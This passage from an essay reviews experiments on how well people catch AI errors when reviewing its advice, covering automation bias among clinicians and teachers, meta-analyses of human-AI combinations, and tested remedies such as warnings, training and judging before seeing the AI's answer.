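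Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, chose an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on ordinary hospital X-rays. It was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, which were of arms, hands and fingers. The 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with its verdict and a confidence percentage. Their accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong.

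The participants started out more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong, so they were fairly well placed to resist its mistakes. The researchers report a statistically significant change on the examinations the AI got right, but not on those it got wrong. The AI gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence, so selective review would not have caught it.

On these figures, the AI helps on average as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time, because 26% of the 13.4-point gain from right verdicts is about the same as 74% of the 4.8-point loss from wrong ones. For the students, who gained 13 points from right verdicts and lost 9.6 from wrong ones, the break-even point is about 42%. These thresholds would shift with a different AI, since people who trusted it more would follow both its right and its wrong verdicts more often.

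The radiography results, however, may not apply well to hospital practice. Before seeing the AI's feedback, participants answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. About 43% of them viewed the X-rays on a phone. People who can hardly see a fracture have little reason to keep their own opinion when the AI disagrees, and they lose little by dropping it.

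In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right diagnosis in none of four decisions, while fully trained clinicians did so in four of six. The difference is statistically significant, but these ten decisions concerned only two children, and one different decision by a trainee would have raised the trainees' accuracy from 0% to 25%.

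The clinicians made 24 of 42 decisions correctly with the software and 28 of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right.

In one of the two cases, the researchers had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis from the notes but missed a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who used the software got the case right, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it. Clinicians overlooking or discounting the sentence may explain as much of the result as clinicians deferring to the software (automation bias).

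In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses during the conversation. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

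Doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI even when they couldn't see its suggestions, so the suggestions can't explain the whole 57%. The researchers ran the assistant hidden in the background of the other 120 consultations. It was wrong in 47 of them, and in 19 of those (40%) the doctor made the same mistake. Many of the cases were difficult for both doctors and AI. Taken at face value, the visible suggestions account for only about 8 of the 29 matching diagnoses. Even that could be chance, because the adjusted difference between the two groups, 17 percentage points, has a confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8.

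A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI will catch few of its errors, even if they never defer to it. Telling them to be more sceptical won't help much, because they would have given the same answer themselves. They need more information about the case, or a colleague who thinks differently.

Overall, the assistant helped the Madrid doctors. After adjustment, their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors had no reference works in either condition, and the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases. In the easiest quarter of the cases, the assistant appeared to reduce accuracy by 7.7 points, although this analysis was exploratory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

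### Whether people notice after many cases

A reviewer who misses a single AI error might still notice a pattern after dozens of them. Physicians had that chance in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

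In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the AI's labels for patients' sensitivity to the drug had no bearing on recovery: 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians still gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, and they struggled to learn from patients' outcomes that the labels were meaningless. How reliable they thought the AI was did not predict how closely they followed it. In a second experiment the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to realise that too. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found similar results among anonymous internet users.

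One reason may be that following the labels makes them look right. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and to 15 of the other 30. About 18 patients in the first group will recover (24 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2), but only 13 or 14 in the second (15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.2). A physician who compares recoveries without allowing for who got the drug will conclude that the AI was right. The physician needs to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, which is difficult when nearly everyone in a group has been treated.

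The same problem exists outside medicine. An employer who interviews only the applicants a hiring tool rates highly will never find out how the rejected ones would have performed, so the employer may learn little about the tool's mistakes even after years of using it.

The experiment's artificial design made the AI's errors harder to catch in one way and easier in another. Because the disease and the drug were invented, the physicians couldn't draw on their medical knowledge, which is much of what a doctor would normally use to question an AI. But they also got an immediate, unambiguous result for each of 60 patients in a row, which few doctors ever do. If people can't learn from feedback that good, the slow and patchy feedback of ordinary work is unlikely to correct them.

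### Whether expertise protects reviewers

The best-known earlier evidence on expertise comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

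Some of the later evidence also suggests that wrong AI advice affects less experienced people more. In the radiography study, wrong verdicts lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified staff's by 4.3, and students said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their mind (33% versus 19%). A larger study tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the research, explanations of wrong diagnoses reduced lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, but even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

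But the Greek teachers most swayed by the AI label included the better educated and the more technologically confident, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The Pakistani physicians had studied the weaknesses of AI and still followed its errors. These results would be easier to reconcile if knowledge of the case, rather than knowledge of AI, protects a reviewer. An experienced dermatologist can compare an explanation with thousands of lesions they remember. Being good with computers doesn't help a teacher judge what mark an exercise deserves, and it may make them trust software more. The physicians treating an invented disease had no relevant knowledge to use, and they did about as badly as lay people. This explanation fits most of the experiments here, but none of them tested it directly.

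Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians could also sometimes be too sceptical of good advice. When the autism software was right, the fully trained clinicians made the correct decision in 9 of 16 cases and the trainees in 11 of 16. This is possible, but a difference of two decisions is very weak evidence for it.

In Madrid, the quarter of doctors who did worst without the assistant gained about 35 points from using it, while the better half showed no clear gain. The true difference is probably smaller. The researchers judged ability from the same unassisted consultations that they used as the baseline, so a doctor who was merely unlucky in those would appear both weak and greatly helped. If the pattern holds, employers face an awkward choice of reviewers, because junior staff are cheaper and benefit most from an AI's help but are also the least able to catch its errors.

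### How far the results carry over to ordinary work

In all of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate.

| Reviewers | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan | 50% in the group with flawed advice | Planted | Physicians with good AI advice |
| Teachers in Greece | 100% | Planted | The same mark from a "colleague" |
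| Radiographers and students | 43% | The AI's own | The same people before AI feedback |
| Clinicians assessing autism | 24% | The AI's own | Decisions with correct advice or no software |
| Family doctors in Madrid | 36% | The AI's own | Consultations with the AI hidden |

These experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch AI errors. Research on rare targets suggests that people look harder for things they find often, so reviewers who meet an error in every second or third case are probably more alert than they would be at work. They also have no time to become complacent, since each Greek teacher marked only one exercise and each radiographer saw only three examinations.

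Other features of these experiments may lower catch rates. A doctor who misses an error in a written case does not harm a patient, risk losing a licence or have to face an angry family. The teachers earned a 50-cent donation to charity for each survey they completed. Some participants will have made less effort than they would with a real patient or pupil. Fictional cases also lack many of the clues people use to catch mistakes. The Madrid doctors could not order a blood test or look anything up, and nobody in these experiments could ask a patient to come back for another visit.

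The choice of errors matters at least as much. Researchers can get almost any catch rate they like by planting absurd mistakes or very subtle ones. Some check the errors they plant. Goulas and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the exercises and checked that their invented errors resembled its real ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, ChatGPT drafted the fictional patients and the diagnoses, and a physician confirmed that each recommendation was as right or wrong as intended. This makes the answer key reliable, but it also produces cases with one clear answer, which real patients often don't have.

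Because these influences pull in opposite directions, the experiments are a poor basis for predicting the catch rate in a particular workplace, such as whether a hospital's doctors will catch 40% or 70% of errors. They are better at comparing conditions. When researchers assign good and bad advice at random, a difference in decisions that is too large to be chance must come from the advice, so the results are a good reason to believe that wrong AI advice makes professionals' decisions worse than good advice does.

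The size of the loss also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The Pakistani physicians lost about 12 points on average when half of the advice contained errors. If only 2% of the advice had contained errors, and each error had still lost them 23 points, the average loss would have been less than half a point. Each error might well do more damage if the physicians had stopped expecting errors, but even if the loss per error doubled, the average would stay under one point. A large loss in an experiment full of errors is therefore compatible with a small overall loss in practice, even if the few patients whose cases the AI gets wrong suffer severe harm.

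None of these researchers measured harm to patients or pupils. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence for impaired performance comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems fair for the size of the effects, but their existence is harder to doubt, because bad advice has misled physicians in different countries, with different tools and on different tasks. It is still uncertain how often people overrule a wrong system in their own jobs, where they have their own records and colleagues to consult. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often did so when a fault produced incorrect risk scores.

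## Experiments comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone

To find out whether human review makes decisions better or worse, researchers compare the decisions of people who use an AI with those of people working alone and of the AI alone. Reviewers can improve the final decisions even if they miss many AI errors, and can make them worse even if they catch many, because they may also overrule good advice.

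In one such experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision 69%. Per 1,000 reviews, people with the AI made 140 fewer errors than people alone, but 40 more than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites the hotel-review experiment and distinguishes two benchmarks. Human augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone, and human–AI synergy means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. The experiment showed augmentation but not synergy.

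If the law forbids an AI to decide by itself, it is enough for people with AI to do better than people alone (augmentation). Synergy requires them to do better than both people alone and the AI alone. When people are better than the AI, synergy is a harder test than beating the AI alone, because people reviewing the AI's output may do better than the AI alone and still do worse than people working without it.

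### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles human review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

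In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Most human review is closer to choosing, because the reviewer decides whether to accept an output, though a doctor who rewrites half of an AI scribe's note is also creating.

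The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The combination also did better in Cabrera's experiment, where people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%.

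Random overruling is enough to explain the losses. A person who overruled the AI at random would have an accuracy between their own and the AI's, so if the AI were better, the pair would do worse than the AI alone. In the harm model, such a reviewer spoils correct outputs more often than they repair wrong ones. Random overruling can't explain the gains, because it can't make the pair more accurate than both the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the idea that knowledge of the case protects a reviewer from bad advice.

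*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The most recent update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again. It collected experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Difference in standard deviations | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI experiments, as of October 2026 |
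|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The loss looks larger than before, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Since peer review takes months, most of the experiments probably used weaker models than today's. If the earlier pattern holds, stronger models will make it harder for people to add anything on tasks where AI already outperforms them.

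Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results comparing people with AI to people alone also include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI.

Organisations also see only the outcomes of the arrangement they use, so they can't tell from those outcomes whether a person alone or the AI alone would have done better. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose redoing a random selection of tasks with a person alone or the AI alone, and assigning more tasks to whichever comparison is harder to settle. They also reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. But on a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, people and AI together did better than either alone.

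*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful reading of the older experiments. It found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis told participants whether their decisions had been right. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people got both explanations from the AI and feedback on outcomes, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by about 0.3, but with explanations and no feedback they did about 0.3 worse.

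So the averages may understate how well experienced staff do when they find out how their cases end. But no study in the analysis varied feedback at random, and the finding for explanations with feedback is based on 24 of the 370 results. Feedback also didn't solve the problem for the physicians who treated 60 patients with an invented disease and learned each outcome immediately. Many reviewers at work get no feedback, and for them the averages may be more relevant.

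### Why radiologists gained nothing from good predictions

An average over such different tasks can't show how people fail to make good use of an AI's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 227 professional radiologists. Each judged chest X-rays in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predicted probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI had learned from images alone. The researchers treated the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

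The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. This supports one premise of the case for human review, that people have useful information the AI lacks.

The radiologists weren't ignoring the AI. Its predictions pulled their estimates closer, shrinking the gap between the two by 18%. They benefited when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did worse when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how people update their beliefs:

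- **Automation neglect** is giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own opinion.
- **Signal dependence neglect** is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it comes from the same X-ray that the radiologist has just looked at.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by four. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the radiologist should move to even odds, or 50%. But the estimate should stay at 20% if the prediction is based only on the same shadow.

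In the model that best fits the data, radiologists overlook this overlap and give the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight, on a logarithmic scale. The radiologist in the example would multiply the odds by 4^0.26, or about 1.4, and arrive at a probability of 26%. That is too high if the AI relied only on the shadow and too low if it had independent evidence.

Automation neglect alone can't make decisions worse, because a person who only underweights good evidence from the AI still adjusts in the right direction. Overlooking the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can lead people to adjust in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a correct calculation would have lowered them.

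These radiologists gave AI too little weight, while other professionals followed a lot of bad advice. The same person can make both mistakes, letting a vague prediction sway them and then discounting a confident one that is right.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. They assumed that a human reading costs $10 and an AI reading is free. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without AI help, because they outperformed the AI where it was unsure.

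In that arrangement, people replace the AI on some cases and never check it on the others, so it is hardly human review. The conclusion also depends on radiologists combining the evidence incorrectly. If training could correct this, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The researchers leave open whether the conclusion applies to generative AI. Their AI gave a probability for each condition, whereas a chatbot's written reasoning gives a reviewer more to check but can also persuade them.

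### Letting people adjust a recommendation

Some people support human review more because it makes AI acceptable than because it corrects errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested both effects with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. They chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

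Letting participants adjust the model's recommendations raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%, but made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile ranks without adjustments and 18.0 with them, a statistically significant difference. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them.

Greater use of the model could still make up for this if the model were more accurate than what people would otherwise use. Review added 0.6 ranks of error per prediction and led people to choose the model seven more times in 100, so the two effects would cancel out if the model's average error were about 8.6 ranks smaller than the alternative's (0.6 ÷ 0.07). The alternative's average error would then be about 26 ranks, about 50% larger than the model's.

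The reviewers in the experiment were at a disadvantage, because they were not experts, got no feedback and had no information about the pupils beyond what the model was given. A teacher who had taught the pupil for a year might well have improved the prediction. The result is a good reason for caution about reviewers who have only the information the AI used, such as a clerk who checks a risk score against the same form used to calculate it.

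### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

If people make a strong AI worse on average, it makes sense to ask them only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions on factual knowledge, science, long texts and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the people were more than 420 members of the public.

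On 952 test questions, the AI alone got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best rules for deciding whose answer to use got 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even perfect routing would have had limited value, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of this potential gain. They relied on the AI's confidence, which was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

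On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Sending these questions to people without AI help would therefore have increased errors. The radiologists, by contrast, did better than their AI when it was unsure. Referring a case to a person because the AI is unsure makes sense only if that person is better than the AI at the hard cases.

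When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, level with the AI's. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where they gained 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. So the help mainly let people copy correct answers the AI would have given anyway, which doesn't reduce the AI's errors.

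Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. That seems partly right, since participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct. But wrong suggestions didn't make people less accurate than when they worked alone. Many of the questions were probably too hard for them, and doctors or scientists might have caught more of the errors.

In another kind of help, the AI split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This worked quite well for questions about long texts but failed on all 17 questions about deception, although a majority of unaided people had got nine of them right. The AI had split the deception questions by what the conversations were about, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the other AI was acting suspiciously, so reviewers couldn't catch the problem.

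### Combining independent judgements

People and AI are more accurate together when neither sees the other's answer first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy.

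Having a second person settle disagreements between a person and an AI can improve accuracy, but it may not help if the AI is much more accurate than the people. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4%, and disagree in 32%. If a second person who is also right 80% of the time settles the disagreements, total accuracy is 64% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 90%. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the same procedure gives 94.4%, slightly less than the AI alone. People's answers would then need to be given less weight than the AI's when they disagree.

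This takes a lot of human labour, as any second independent reading does. But it fits the radiology results, since a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's prediction can't count the same shadow twice, once from the image and once from the prediction. Whoever combines the answers still needs to allow for the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share.

### Whether review prevents rare, severe errors

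Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues say that keeping people involved may be worthwhile, even when the AI is more accurate, if people prevent rare errors that do great damage. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them severe. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a severe error does 100, the total harm is 545 units (45 + 500). If human review results in 60 errors but only two severe ones, accuracy falls from 95% to 94% and harm falls by more than half, to 258 units (58 + 200).

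None of these experiments properly tests whether reviewers correct large errors more often than small ones. The closest is Sele and Chugunova's, which found the opposite. Participants adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and their adjustments were smaller when the error was large (9.6 ranks against 11.3). But participants had no way of seeing which errors were large, because a large error usually meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than the nine facts they were given suggested. In other work, a large error can be easier to spot as well as more dangerous, as with a tenfold overdose on a prescription.

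The radiology study partly measures harm, because it counts a missed condition as about twice as bad as a false alarm. But it does not distinguish a missed condition that would have killed the patient from one that would have made no difference.

Directly testing whether human review reduces rare, severe AI errors would take a very large trial. If an AI alone makes a severe error in one case in 1,000 and review halves that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 cases with review and 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening was about that big, but it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, not with AI alone. Researchers could use fewer cases by planting severe errors, but reviewers may check more carefully than they would if such errors were rare.

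## Experiments on making review work better

Reviewers accept many wrong AI outputs and also change some right ones, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious may do as much harm as good. A useful remedy should help them tell wrong outputs from right ones, or at least steer them towards the less harmful kind of mistake.

### The effort of making a correction

Reporting an error often creates work, because a clerk who rejects an AI's figure may have to find the right one and type it in. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work discourages people from reporting errors. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the AI's figure for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves,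 imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

The researchers independently randomized three things, which produced eight conditions. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the rest. The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

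Participants who had to enter the right value flagged fewer figures than those who only had to flag errors. They missed more of the AI's errors but overcorrected less. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra effort seems mainly to have made people want stronger evidence before they called something an error, although the paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors.

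This trade-off could be better at work than in the experiment. Wrong figures outnumbered correct ones by four to three in the experiment, and accuracy held steady, so overcorrection must have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points for every point that misses rose. If an AI gets only 4% of its outputs wrong, the same shift would prevent far more mistakes than it caused. It could still do harm where a missed error is much more dangerous than a needless change, as with drug doses. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the flagged ones, which removes the incentive to leave errors unflagged but takes more people.

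The type of error mattered far more than the design of the task. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. In one table the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, and 21% of participants left it unchanged. An employer would probably gain more by sending the technical figures to someone who knows the rules than by redesigning the form.

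### Choosing and paying reviewers

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they overcorrected more. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Suspicion helped in this experiment because most of the scored figures were wrong. A person who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time, and a person who accepted every figure 43%. With an AI that is wrong in 4% of cases, the first person would be right 4% of the time and the second 96%. Sceptics might still do better with a reliable AI if they are more careful as well as more suspicious, but this experiment can't separate care from suspicion, so it doesn't show that employers should hire sceptics.

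The bonus made no meaningful difference. But it was only £0.75, and only the most accurate 10% received it, so it averaged 7.5 pence per participant, about 4% of the basic fee of £1.95.

Payment did help in an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong, and a financial incentive raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without the AI scored 27%, so the incentive recovered seven of the 18 points lost with the AI. Some participants had evidently not been trying very hard. But pay can't help reviewers who don't know the reporting rules.

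### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people is the easiest remedy, and the results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified 60 tissue samples for an invented disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave advice on every sample and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its mistake.

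The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy. The second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the error rates for the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors while the AI was advising | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
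|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, "20% wrong" appears to work better than "80% correct", but the difference between those two groups could be chance. The only clear difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but the same warning made almost no difference in the third while the AI was advising.

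Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people from repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. The evidence is indirect. At that stage, people who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not make significantly more errors than those who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

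People followed the AI's bad advice even though most knew it made mistakes, so not knowing can't be the main problem. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants with AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice, whether or not they had received the warning. Those who had noticed errors estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People without AI got only 4% of the samples wrong, so the samples weren't especially hard and participants could have answered without the advice.

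The warnings did little harm in these experiments. Warned participants did about as well as the others when the AI was right, probably because they could see for themselves which colour was in the majority. A warning may be more harmful where people can't easily check. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports on image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. The AI's advice got worse as the task went on, and urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

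### Teaching people how AI fails

A lesson can go further than a warning by explaining why the AI makes mistakes and how to check for them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly. The others read only a short introduction.

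Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. If both shifts carried over to a workplace where the AI gets 4% of its outputs wrong, reviewers would reject about three more wrong outputs and 170 more correct ones in every 1,000.

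Students who rejected a wrong suggestion often still got the puzzle wrong. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong suggestions and then solved the puzzle only 22 times. That is 32%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. A reviewer who suspects an error but can't do the task will often replace it with another, unless they can pass the case to somebody else.

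With 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Puppart and Aru cite earlier studies in which short texts reduced over-reliance, including one five-minute text that also made people less likely to reject good advice. On the other hand, they excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, and an employer can't exclude staff who skim a page of guidance.

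Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop in which they discussed faulty AI answers, predicted whether a question to the AI would produce a good answer, and revised the question if it didn't. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

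Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% among the others, but both groups used most of the complete ones (74% and 79%). After an incomplete question, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better. This looks more like improved judgement than general distrust.

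The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and two days is a short time. The workshop may have worked because pupils practised on actual answers, but the Pakistani physicians in the earlier trial had 20 hours of training and still followed many of ChatGPT's errors.

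### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, they can compare the two and check any differences. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues argued in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two versions: having people decide first and delaying the AI's recommendation. According to the paper, researchers have mostly tested such measures on choices with a right answer. They may suit writing less well, because people who use AI to write faster don't want interruptions.

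The skin-diagnosis experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong explanations misled the public more than physicians, also varied whether people first judged an image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. A randomly chosen group judged each image without the AI, then saw its suggestion and gave a final answer. The others saw the suggestion immediately, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden.

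The order made almost no difference to the accuracy of the final answers. The estimated differences were half a percentage point for the public and two points for the physicians, and chance could easily explain both. For the physicians, though, the confidence interval runs from −9 to +5 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

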